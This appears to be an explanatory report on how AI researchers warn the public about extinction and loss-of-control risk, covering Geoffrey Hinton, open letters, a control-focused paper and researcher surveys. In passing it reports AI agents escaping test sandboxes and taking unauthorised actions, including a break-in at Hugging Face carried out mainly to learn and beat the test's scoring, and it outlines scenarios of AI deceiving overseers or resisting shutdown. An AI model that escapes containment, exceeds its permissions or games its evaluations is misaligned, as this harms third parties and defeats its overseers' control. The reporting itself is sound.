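# How AI researchers warn the public about risk, and who does the warning

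## What does it mean for scientists to warn about their own field?

Since 2023 a growing number of artificial intelligence researchers have said in public that the technology they work on could do enormous harm. Some think it could kill everyone. Scientists in other fields have given public warnings too. Physicists spoke up about the atomic bomb in the 1940s, molecular biologists about gene splicing in the 1970s, and climate scientists about carbon emissions from the 1980s on. Like AI researchers, the physicists and biologists were worried about things they had made themselves, while the climate scientists were mostly worried about fuel that other people burned. All of them had to decide who should speak, in what form, and whether to continue the research in the meantime.

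An *insider* is someone who works, or recently worked, on the technology they warn about. Many people who warn about AI aren't insiders. Associated Press' *‘Godfather of AI’ leaves Google, warns of tech’s dangers* (2023) lists Elon Musk, Noam Chomsky and Henry Kissinger among those alarmed, but reports that the worries of people inside AI research were attracting particular attention.

A *warning* is a public statement that a technology may cause serious harm, such as "this could go badly wrong", with or without a proposed remedy. *Advocacy* is a public effort to bring about a particular decision or policy, such as the passage of a bill. Many public statements are both, and a reader can accept the warning while rejecting the policy.

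Warning is also different from whistleblowing. A whistleblower discloses wrongdoing or concealed facts. If an engineer reveals that her company skipped a safety test it had promised to run, outsiders can check whether the test results exist. A warning need not involve a secret or a culprit. The same engineer could believe that all her colleagues behave well and still expect the whole enterprise to end in disaster. That is a judgement about the future, which no leaked document can settle. Warning also differs from ordinary science communication, because someone can explain to the public how a chatbot predicts the next word without claiming that anything is dangerous.

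AI researchers warn of roughly two kinds of risk. One is misuse, where people use AI to design biological weapons, launch cyberattacks or cripple infrastructure. The other is loss of control, where an AI system deceives its overseers, copies itself or resists attempts to shut it down. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* adds a scenario that makes loss of control much worse, in which AI improves AI faster than people can follow, until the result is too capable for its makers to contain. Researchers call AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual work *superintelligence*. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, and either misuse or loss of control might in principle lead to such an outcome. Many of the insiders covered in this report work, or used to work, at a *frontier lab*, a company that develops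 the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

### Four tasks, and who might do them

Getting from a hazard to a law against it involves four different jobs: finding the hazard, assessing how likely and how bad it is, telling the public about it, and campaigning for a remedy.

A case from the summer of 2026 shows how different the jobs of finding a risk, assessing it, publicising it and persuading a government to act can be. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran a task on finding software vulnerabilities 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs, according to CNews' *«Крестный отец ИИ» призвал запретить сверхмощные нейросети* (2026), AI agents got out of the test environment, and they took 19 unauthorised actions in total. Those counts are findings, but what the 10 runs imply about more capable models outside a test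 is a matter of assessment, and two competent people could agree on the count and disagree completely about the implication. Telling a newspaper is a third job, and persuading a minister to license such models is a fourth, for which being good at running the test is little preparation.

There are three basic ways to divide this work. The simplest is for every researcher to do all four tasks. The people who speak publicly then know the evidence firsthand, but each loses research time and has to learn to deal with reporters and legislators, which many scientists dislike and do badly.

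Alternatively, a few researchers specialise in public announcements and campaigning while their colleagues continue doing research. In theory, this uses talent more sensibly. But the public sees only those few and may take them for the whole field, and they gradually move away from the work that gave them their authority.

Separate organisations, such as a professional society, a standing panel of experts, or a pressure group with its own staff, can take over the announcing and campaigning. Researchers then get on with research, and the message reaches the public through people who may never have trained a model. Real fields combine this arrangement with others, in proportions that change over time. But any division of labour needs a way to pass a finding from one person to the next without distorting it.

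### Geoffrey Hinton, from finding to campaigning

Geoffrey Hinton, a British-Canadian computer scientist born in 1947, is the best-known AI researcher to have gone through all four tasks. He spent most of his career on neural networks, which learn from examples by adjusting a great many numerical weights. Few people thought this promising when he began, but nearly all of today's leading AI systems rest on it. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, and the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield. Google bought his small company for $44 million in 2013, and *Hinton Leaves Google With Regrets* describes him as a vice president and engineering fellow there by 2023.

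By his own account, Geoffrey Hinton's discovery came partly from working at Google. He told Ben Lazarus of the Spectator in May 2023 that Google had a large language model, PaLM, that could explain why a joke was funny, and that this shocked him. Before then, he had worried about particular uses of AI, such as autonomous weapons, but had more or less ignored the idea that AI might wipe out humanity.

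A machine's ability to explain jokes is, by itself, little evidence of danger. Hinton connected the two with an argument. He told the BBC that digital systems can run as many copies with the same weights, and that whatever one copy learns, all the others can have at once, as if 10,000 people each knew whatever any one of them had learned. Taylor (2023), in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ warns of ‘nightmare scenario’*, collected this and other interviews from the same week, including one in which Hinton imagined AI systems that set their own subgoals and come to seek more power. Hinton moved quickly from the claim that machines may become a better form of intelligence to the claim that they would replace us, but other researchers can examine each claim and accept the first without the second.

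In December 2024 Hinton put the chance that AI causes human extinction within thirty years at 10 to 20 per cent; he had previously said 10 per cent, without a date. Such figures are estimates, even when they come from a Nobel laureate, and aren't calculated the way an insurance premium is. Axios explains that inside a lab, a 10 per cent chance of doom can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something without precedent, whereas a passenger who heard the same number from Boeing's head of safety would get off the plane. IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026) cautions that scientists still dispute the scale and likelihood of the risks.

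On 1 May 2023, the New York Times reported that Geoffrey Hinton was leaving Google. He told MIT Technology Review he was leaving because he wanted to discuss AI safety without worrying about the effect on Google's business. "As long as I'm paid by Google, I can't do that," he said. Two days after the Times article, he told the audience at a technology conference that he was sounding the alarm, MIT Sloan reported.

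Hinton denied on Twitter that he had left Google in order to criticise it, and DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) quotes him as saying that "Google has acted very responsibly". His warning wasn't whistleblowing, because he alleged no misconduct and revealed no hidden document, and the joke-explaining model was no secret. His resignation removed a conflict of interest. But he was 75, had won a Turing Award and had sold a company, and most worried researchers can't leave on those terms.

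He spent more and more of the following years campaigning. In August 2024 he joined Bengio and others in a letter supporting SB 1047, a California bill that would have required risk assessments from the developers of the most expensive models. By the autumn of 2026 he was making a new demand nearly every month. On 7 September he called on governments to ban developers from building super-powerful AI systems, CNews reported. In October he joined 400 scientists who want a global body for AI containment, according to Constantin's *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (2026). That month he also answered an attack on his predictions by Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. He has also asked for an AI equivalent of the US Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines. According to Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'*, a company would have to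 give an independent authority good statistical evidence that a model does more good than harm before releasing it.

People who propose an approval agency assume that some models will pass, while people who propose a ban assume that one sort of system shouldn't exist, at least for now. Someone can hold both views about different systems, as Hinton seems to. But knowing how neural networks learn gives a person much more authority on whether the systems are dangerous than on which of these remedies would work.

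His tone has changed as well. In 2023 he praised Google; in November 2026 he told the Guardian that Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, understand the risks but would rather have the money. That month he also predicted, as Booth (2026) reported in *AI ‘godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton*, that AI could cause a large-scale incident in 2026 or 2027, such as a temporary blackout of financial or power systems. This prediction is unusually checkable because it will look better or worse by the end of 2027, whereas an extinction estimate that covers thirty years can't be tested soon.

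Hinton appears to regard warning the public as his job. In a documentary released around that time, he explains that his reputation has made him a spokesman and that he feels a duty to use it for the cause, according to Știrile ProTV's *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale”, Geoffrey Hinton*. He has openly chosen to specialise in this role. One consequence is that by November 2026, three and a half years after he left Google, he was relying on somebody else for news of how close the danger was. By then it was a stretch to describe him as someone who "recently worked" on the technology.

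That person was Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who helped develop the method of training chatbots on human feedback and who had joined the company's board in September. He spoke in Toronto at the Hinton Lectures, a series Hinton organises, which NTV's *Yapay zekanın babasından yeni uyarı* (2026) dates to 9–11 November. Christiano said that an AI takeover is something like a coin flip if the labs build as fast as they can and nobody intervenes. In September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control within three years at 15 per cent. In La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026), Hinton said that Christiano says it could happen in the next 18 months, that this is terrifying, and that he would tell a group of government leaders so on Friday.

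On Friday, 13 November, Hinton addressed the European Union's leaders in Dublin, at what The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning* calls their first in-depth discussion of AI. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI company Mistral, also spoke to them. Afterwards, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen told the press that Hinton had urged Europe to take the lead in creating a global system of AI governance, according to Interfax's *Лидеры стран ЕС обсудили в Дублине контроль передовых систем ИИ*.

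Hinton publicized Christiano's assessment, and within days the matter was before heads of government. It's hard to imagine Christiano getting it there as fast by himself. But Christiano had attached a condition to his estimate of even odds, and Hinton, in the remark that La Nouvelle Tribune quotes, gave the date without the condition. One remark to a reporter isn't much to go on, and Hinton may have been more careful in Dublin. Still, we should expect conditions like this to get lost when someone repeats another person's estimate.

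### Warning about a thing while building it

Hinton left, but many others who warn about AI still work on it, which puzzles most people when they first hear the warnings. In September 2026, a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the labs of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who still leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed him. The team works on making AI systems do what their developers intend. Hubinger put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10 per cent and said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Dario Amodei, still Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25 per cent.

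An opinion piece that NDTV carried that week offers three explanations. Some builders think the benefits, such as an end to poverty or disease, are worth the risk. Some think nobody can learn to make dangerous AI safe without access to it. Others think a rival will build it anyway, so it is better for a responsible company to build it first. The piece treats the race between companies as perhaps the most important explanation, and it is the hardest for any one person to escape. Hinton has said much the same of Anthropic, which researchers founded after leaving OpenAI over safety. In the newsletter *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning*, he describes the company as "caught in a bind" because it must raise money to compete, which pulls it away from its purpose.

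Other explanations are less charitable, and Hinton attributes some executives' behavior to greed. Weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public, Axios found that many people saw Hubinger's post as either a blunder or calculated fear marketing. Marketing doesn't easily explain why researchers gave similar warnings for years before there were shares to sell. Some company statements may still be marketing, and the earlier warnings don't show that the fears are correct.

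Hinton has applied to himself the argument that a rival would build the technology anyway. In 2023 he said he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't. Two years later he told Zhao (2025), in *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, that without him things might have come a week or two later, so he didn't feel very guilty. But the podcast introduction to Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Geoffrey Hinton vs. The End of the World* says AI as we know it might not exist without him. Others had proposed versions of backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, before the famous 1986 paper he co-wrote. The field therefore probably didn't depend on him alone, though a week or two still sounds like too low an estimate of the delay.

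If Hinton is right that he sped up AI development by a fortnight, an ordinary researcher who resigns presumably slows it down by less. His excuse for building AI therefore also implies that quitting achieves very little, except that the person can then speak freely, and the value of that depends on how many people listen. Hinton's resignation achieved a great deal in this way, but a second-year doctoral student's would achieve close to nothing. His advice to young researchers fits this, since it points them towards research. In U of T News' *Why Geoffrey Hinton is worried about the future of AI*, he asks them to compare how many people are making these systems better with how many are trying to stop them getting out of control, and then to consider where they could make the most impact.

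## What have AI researchers said together in public, and what followed?

Since 2015, AI researchers have made a series of joint statements, mostly as open letters, each with a short text and a list of names. A researcher whom no newspaper would interview can still sign one alongside a thousand colleagues. The public learns more about what the signatories believe when a letter makes a specific demand, but fewer people sign it because some would prefer a slightly different demand.

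### The 2015 letter and the pause letter

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with existential risk, published a letter asking for more research on how to make AI robust and beneficial. Anyone could sign it on the institute's website, and thousands did, including Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and many well-known AI researchers. The letter described the risks only as "potential pitfalls", so a signatory might have had either superintelligence or unreliable self-driving cars in mind.

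Eight years later, on 22 March 2023, FLI made a much harder request, calling on AI labs to stop for six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Again anyone could sign, and Struckman and Kupiec (2023), in *Why They're Worried*, report more than 50,000 signatures in under two months. FLI had approached hundreds of leading researchers and industry figures weeks before publication, and Struckman and Kupiec think these experts' names made the letter famous.

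FLI's demand to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 applied to a handful of companies, and FLI didn't want to halt AI research in general. It was less clear how anyone would decide before training whether a system would be more powerful than GPT-4, or when training could resume. FLI wanted labs to build powerful systems only once "we are confident" about the effects, but it didn't define who "we" were or how confident they had to be.

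Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, who wrote their paper for a course at MIT, asked why people had signed the letter. They emailed 143 signatories, most of them among the earliest, got 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people. Almost none of them had signed seriously hoping for a six-month pause, and a large majority didn't expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter describe. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, said he "disagreed with almost every line", and another signatory hadn't read the whole letter.

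The signatories thought AI development was moving too fast and wanted people to notice. Some hoped to reach developers, and others regulators or the public. Peter Reiner, a professor at the University of British Columbia, thought the letter made it somewhat easier for companies to justify being cautious. The signatories' worries included misinformation, emotional attachment to chatbots, lost jobs and the concentration of power, and many cared more about these than about extinction.

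The paper was not peer-reviewed, and about three quarters of the people whom Struckman and Kupiec emailed contributed nothing. The two also wrote to extra people at MIT, because an email from an MIT address would reach them. So nobody can work out from their interviews what fraction of the 50,000 wanted a pause. But one signatory rejected nearly every line, which is enough to show that a signature need not mean agreement with the headline.

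### One sentence about extinction

Two months after the pause letter, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a statement of only one sentence. The *Statement on AI Risk* says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center sought signatures from AI scientists and other notable figures, and several hundred signed. They included Yoshua Bengio, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and Hinton, who had not signed the pause letter. Bill Gates, a US congressman and several Chinese professors also signed.

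The Center said it wanted to create *common knowledge*, which means that everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. In 2022, a researcher who worried about extinction could easily assume that her colleagues would find the idea silly. That was harder to assume after they had all seen the same list of names. The one-sentence statement suited this aim because it proposed no remedy, and fewer people would have signed if they had needed to agree on one.

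The extinction statement tells a reader very little about its signers' views beyond their shared concern. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 1 per cent could sign it, and so could someone who put it at 50 per cent. Sam Altman could sign it and keep building AI, and someone who wanted his company shut down could sign it too. Signers of the pause letter had endorsed a fairly precise remedy for all sorts of reasons, whereas signers of the extinction statement agreed on a reason but may not have agreed on anything about the remedy.

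In June 2024, a much smaller group of thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic asked AI companies to let their staff speak about risks. Six of them were anonymous, according to The Hill. According to Engadget's summary, they wanted a culture of open criticism, an anonymous way to alert regulators and the public, and an end to retaliation and to contracts that silence people. Their request was also much more precise, because a company could agree to or refuse each part and outsiders could find out which it had done.

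In October 2025 FLI made its strongest demand so far, a prohibition on developing superintelligence until it had strong public support and there was broad scientific consensus that it would be safe. The Center for AI Safety reported in its newsletter that over 50,000 people had signed, from both sides of American politics. Because anyone could sign, the total is a poor guide to what AI researchers think. FLI didn't explain who would decide whether scientists had reached a consensus, or how a regulator would recognise a superintelligence project before it succeeded.

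### Pacing the Frontier

Only employees of frontier AI companies could sign the letter of 28 July 2026, "Pacing the Frontier". A GitHub user, akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list that day and counted 1,134 signatories, of whom 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. The total had reached 1,324 by early August, according to Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*. The signatories included Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao.

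They argued that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition stops each company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of frontier AI development, but they didn't yet ask anyone to slow down. Peter Wildeford, who works on policy at the AI Policy Network and had talked to many of them, told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that they wanted the option of a pause, not a pause itself.

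The letter doesn't specify the tools. Nolan's experts had in mind some neutral, government-backed way to verify that a slowdown is happening and to hold every company to the same rules at the same time. That would be hard to do, and the signatories did not say who would do the verifying, what they would measure, or what would trigger a slowdown.

This time, seventy of the first signatories also left comments, so their disagreements were clear without interviews. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, a post in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, collects some of the comments, including three from signatories at OpenAI. Dean Ball, the company's head of strategic futures, didn't know whether or when it would be necessary to slow down, but thought it negligent not to have a plan for how. Leo Gao wrote that we must coordinate to slow down in order to survive.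 Micah Carroll mentioned an indefinite ban as something the world might urgently want in the near future.

Mowshowitz thinks the vagueness was deliberate and wise, because a more explicit text would have lost signatories. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, objected to the phrase "emerging risks". He suspected that readers would think of models that break out of test environments, while signatories privately meant machines that replace humanity. He also argued that if engineers disagreed this badly over whether a bridge would collapse, they wouldn't open a joint statement with the bridge's potential to improve commutes.

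Soares expected people to read the letter as milder than it was, but the Daily Wire, a conservative American site, overstated it, reporting that the scientists were begging the government to force a speed limit on AI.

Andrew Trask, whom Mowshowitz quotes, estimated the share of each company's employees who signed by dividing its signatures by the number of employees LinkedIn shows. He got 9.8 per cent for Anthropic, 3.3 per cent for OpenAI and 1.9 per cent for Google and DeepMind. These percentages are rough, and they cover more than researchers, since LinkedIn counts people in sales and administration and the signatories include a recruiter and an account executive. Mowshowitz thinks the share was much higher among the biggest names, which seems right given how many chief scientists signed.

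OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, so the employees who signed it weren't defying their employers. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports Altman saying that OpenAI had helped shape the wording. Presumably, then, the text contains nothing that OpenAI found unacceptable. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories withheld their names.

Willison describes another letter, dated 24 July, in which 235 companies defended open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI joined the letter late. Nobody can recall such a model once its developer has published it, so AI development would be harder to pace if many were available. Neither letter commits a company to much, which is the only reason a company can consistently sign one and endorse the other.

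### Testimonies and a paper

In September 2026, Palisade Research, an AI safety nonprofit, used video interviews instead of a shared text. Its project, frominside.ai, features people who work or used to work at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. Palisade had recorded 22 interviews and published 12, according to smartmania.cz's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. It found the interviewees through its own contacts and admits that they aren't representative and that too many come from safety teams.

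Each of them speaks in their own words, so viewers don't have to guess what a signature meant. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compares the chance of extinction to a coin flip. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts it at 10 per cent or more. His colleague Mary Phuong advises viewers to be suspicious of her because a lab pays her. The interviewees make no joint demand. Nanda stays at his lab because he believes his work reduces the risk, while Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thinks AI development needs real government oversight.

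On 28 September, Chan, Winter, Barto and colleagues published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), which Olson (2026) reported the same day in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*. The paper is closer to an argument than an open letter, and nobody else could sign it. It has 22 authors, by the count of 정 (2026) in *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"*. They include Hinton, Bengio, Pachocki, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, took no part, as HotNews.ro notes in *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă*. The references in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) list the paper as a working paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI and Cambridge AI Safety and Policy.

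The researchers use the term "intelligence explosion" for the scenario in which AI improves AI, so that years of progress happen in months or less. They think AI is on track to automate most of the research behind the most advanced models within a few years, and possibly all of it. A few thousand people now do this work. Because a company can run many copies of an AI system at once, full automation could add the equivalent of millions more.

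InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) reports that researchers want governments to put auditors inside AI companies. They also want companies to have to report how much of their research is automated, how fast they are progressing, and when they rely on AI for high-stakes research decisions. The researchers say governments should be able to limit how quickly capabilities grow and stop dangerous experiments. They also want governments to have contingency plans before an intelligence explosion begins, because it may be too late to act once it has.

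This is far more specific than anything in the open letters. The authors acknowledge that shortages of computing hardware, diminishing returns to research, or tasks that resist automation could slow or prevent an intelligence explosion. Another weakness is that some of their evidence consists of figures that companies publish about themselves, such as Anthropic's estimate that its systems did 26 per cent of its internal AI research in August with only general supervision, up from 1 per cent in March. Outsiders can't easily check such figures, which is a good argument for the auditors. The company employees signed in a personal capacity, so the paper doesn't commit their employers to anything.

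The warnings got more urgent in November. Christiano (2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*) argued in his Toronto lectures that the industry should probably slow down now, so that it has the security and governance to slow down more sharply later. He told Patel (2026, *Paul Christiano*) that labs should pause further algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Christiano sits on OpenAI's board but was speaking only for himself, and his request goes well beyond the one OpenAI had endorsed in July.

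### Assessment without a campaign

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, after the AI summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. About 100 experts worked on each, with advisers nominated by some 30 countries and several international bodies. The report summarises the evidence on what AI can do, what might go wrong and how well the available safeguards work, and describes researchers' disagreements. It recommends no policies and does not ask the public to sign anything.

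Of the four tasks, the writers take on assessing hazards and leave campaigning to others. A minister who opposes regulation can therefore use their report without endorsing any particular remedy. The report also suits a field with little consensus, because experts who could never sign the same letter can contribute to a chapter that describes both their views. But it is long and slow to produce, and the February 2026 edition couldn't cover anything that happened that summer. The separation between assessment and campaigning is also incomplete, because Bengio signs letters and co-wrote the September paper. Someone who distrusts his campaigning has to rely on the other contributors to keep the assessment impartial.

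### What governments and companies did

FLI got roughly what it asked for in its 2015 open letter. Musk gave the institute $10 million, which it distributed as grants for AI safety research. The letter and the money are easy to connect because FLI organised both. But the request was small and placed no burden on AI companies.

No lab paused after the March 2023 pause letter. Musk, who had signed it, announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. Reiner told Struckman he thought the companies had slowed down somewhat, but conceded that nobody could know how fast they would have gone otherwise.

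Companies and governments did more in the months after the extinction statement. In July 2023 seven companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. In October President Biden ordered the developers of the largest models to report their safety tests, though President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in November 2023 that acknowledged AI's potential for catastrophic harm. Ursula von der Leyen had quoted the extinction statement to the European Parliament that September, but its influence is otherwise hard to separate from that of ChatGPT, which had drawn governments' attention to AI months before the statement.

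The 2025 call for a prohibition hadn't led to one by September 2026, when Hinton was still asking for a ban.

American officials intervened in the industry in 2026, but they started before the July letter. On 7 April Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone undetected for nearly two decades. Axios links this to the Trump administration's new role as gatekeeper. Nolan reports that by late July Anthropic had suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had been forced to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Anthropic had also called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism on 4 June, almost eight weeks before its employees and those of its rivals signed the July letter.

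The day after the July letter appeared, Altman said he had discussed with White House officials the need to pace AI. On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing that outside evaluators work inside the labs, companies coordinate on the speed of progress, and governments cooperate globally. Altman quickly agreed. HotNews.ro reports that both men's companies accepted independent evaluators.

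On 29 September Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a White House accord. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. It also has little to do with the July letter's request for a way to slow all the companies at once, since an auditor can find out only whether a company follows its own rules.

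Meanwhile the companies kept competing. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes OpenAI's early-September release of GPT-6 Astra as part of a burst of progress that was fuelling an argument inside the company about how fast to go. Anthropic also launched a new model that month, although OpenAI held back an even more powerful one. Irving told Reuters, in a report carried by the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, that the labs' version of pacing amounted to "don't speed up a lot". He thought they were exaggerating how hard it was to coordinate and that any of them could simply stop.

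Anthropic's lobbying has also drawn criticism. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, the podcaster Wiblin describes a leaked federal bill that the company had drafted and circulated privately. To halt the training of a model, the Commerce Secretary would have to convince a single court in Washington that the risk was imminent and that no milder measure would work, then prove both points again after 45 days. States would lose most of their existing AI safety laws. Wiblin is hostile to the bill, and Anthropic might defend it as protection against arbitrary orders. But if his description is accurate, Anthropic was proposing to make one of the government's brakes very hard to use, although its chief executive had asked Washington for better ones.

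### Letters or accidents?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped from their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to smartmania.cz, investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test scored them and to beat it.

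OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July, and the letter appeared a week later. Anything a government or company did from August onwards therefore has at least two possible causes. The letter was circulating before it was published, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, but some people probably signed it because of the break-in, so the two causes aren't independent.

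The people involved mostly credit the accident. Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and said it forced OpenAI to pause its own training. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Reuters that many old colleagues had contacted him with worries since the hack. Mowshowitz says that before the hack he would have opposed forcing the labs to slow down, but that afterwards he thought OpenAI in particular might need to halt and fix its models. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, told Patel that this might be the clearest warning shot we ever get (*Ajeya Cotra*, 2026).

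The letter and the break-in came in the same summer, so their effects can't be separated directly, but earlier events allow two comparisons. In 2023 and 2025, researchers published large letters without a comparable accident, and no lab slowed down. In the spring of 2026, the government began to restrict models within weeks or months of an alarming disclosure about Mythos, without a mass letter from employees. Both comparisons suggest that events influence companies and governments more than letters do. They are rough, because the earlier letters demanded more than the July one and the models of 2023 were far weaker.

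The letters may have mattered in a less visible way. If nobody had spent ten years talking about loss of control, officials might have treated the Hugging Face attack as an ordinary cybersecurity incident. Shared wording is one possible sign of this influence, and Amodei's essay does use the July letter's phrase. But Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had signed the letter, and Nolan reports that the company was already arguing in June that the world lacked the tools to pace AI deliberately. The idea may well have come from Anthropic's own research before it appeared in the letter and then in his essay, in which case the repetition isn't evidence that the letter changed anyone's mind.

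By October, lab executives also seemed to expect that regulation would come only after an accident. Herbst (2026), in *The Clause That Can't Fire*, relays an Axios report that leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately preparing for a public revolt after a large AI-related disaster, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, power or water. They believed that no regulation could pass yet, and were hurrying to educate members of Congress to influence the rules that politicians would turn to after such a disaster. OpenAI said that its exercises cover a range of scenarios and that it treats none of them as inevitable. In late November, Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relayed another Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their most capable internal models could be released safely, and that some were questioning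 whether to train new ones at all.

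## Do the researchers who warn speak for the field?

Signature counts can't show how common a worry is among AI researchers, but a survey can give a better estimate if it reaches people who would never have volunteered an opinion. Two large surveys seem to contradict each other. In one, about 3 per cent of AI researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry. In the other, half put the chance of human extinction, or something comparably bad, at 10 per cent or more.

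### What researchers write when nobody suggests an answer

The 3 per cent figure comes from *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a paper by a team at University College London (UCL). The team collected the names of 165,226 people who had posted AI-related papers to a large preprint server since 2020, and emailed a random sample of 99,516. The survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024. The team analysed 4,260 completed responses and believes this is the largest survey of AI researchers so far.

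Tech Brew (2025) reports that 54 per cent of respondents thought AI's benefits outweigh its risks and 33 per cent thought the two roughly balance. Only 9 per cent thought the risks were greater. But we can learn little from this about their views on extinction, because someone who expects AI to cure most diseases and also sees a small chance of disaster could reasonably give any of these answers.

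The team then asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and 3,718 people wrote answers. Team members read the answers and assigned each one to up to three of 51 categories. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6 per cent), misuse (9.9), misinformation (8.8) and jobs (7.1). Existential risk was at 3.4 per cent, below bias, privacy and hype about AI.

The 3.4 per cent understates how many people were worried about advanced AI, because the team counted several related fears separately. Alignment and control came to 4.0 per cent, superintelligent or sentient systems to 2.0, unspecified fears about safety to 1.6, and human disempowerment to 1.0. One answer may appear in several categories, so the combined share of all five could be anywhere from 4 to 12 per cent. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, agrees in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*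 that the 3 per cent isn't the full story. Even 12 per cent would be only about half of the nearly 25 per cent who mentioned harmful, mistaken or careless use.

Some of that 25 per cent may have had catastrophes in mind too. If a researcher feared that terrorists would design a virus with AI, the team would presumably have filed the answer under malicious use. It's hard to know how common this was, because few respondents described a specific case.

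### What they answer when someone asks for a probability

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents. The group collected the 2024 data in December of that year and published them in September 2026. It wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal, and analysed 1,580 responses, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

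AI Impacts asked how likely it is that AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 per cent, but the mean was 18.3 per cent because a minority gave much higher numbers. Across three versions of the question, 51 per cent of respondents put the chance at 10 per cent or more, and 26 per cent put it at 25 per cent or more. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, notes that the 25th percentile was 1 per cent and concludes that the field can't agree on anything. He is right that there is no consensus on the size of the risk.

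These numbers allow a rough comparison with the estimates of people who warn in public. Neel Nanda's "10 per cent or more" and Hinton's 10 to 20 per cent are both ordinary views among the survey's respondents, although Hinton's covers only extinction in the next thirty years. Geoffrey Irving's coin flip would put him in the most worried quarter of respondents. Evan Hubinger also said more than 10 per cent, but for extinction within a decade, which is a much more pessimistic claim than the same number without a deadline.

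As well as extinction, the question covers outcomes in which humanity survives but permanently loses control of its future to machines. A newspaper that reports a 10 per cent chance of extinction has therefore misread the survey.

### One researcher, two answers

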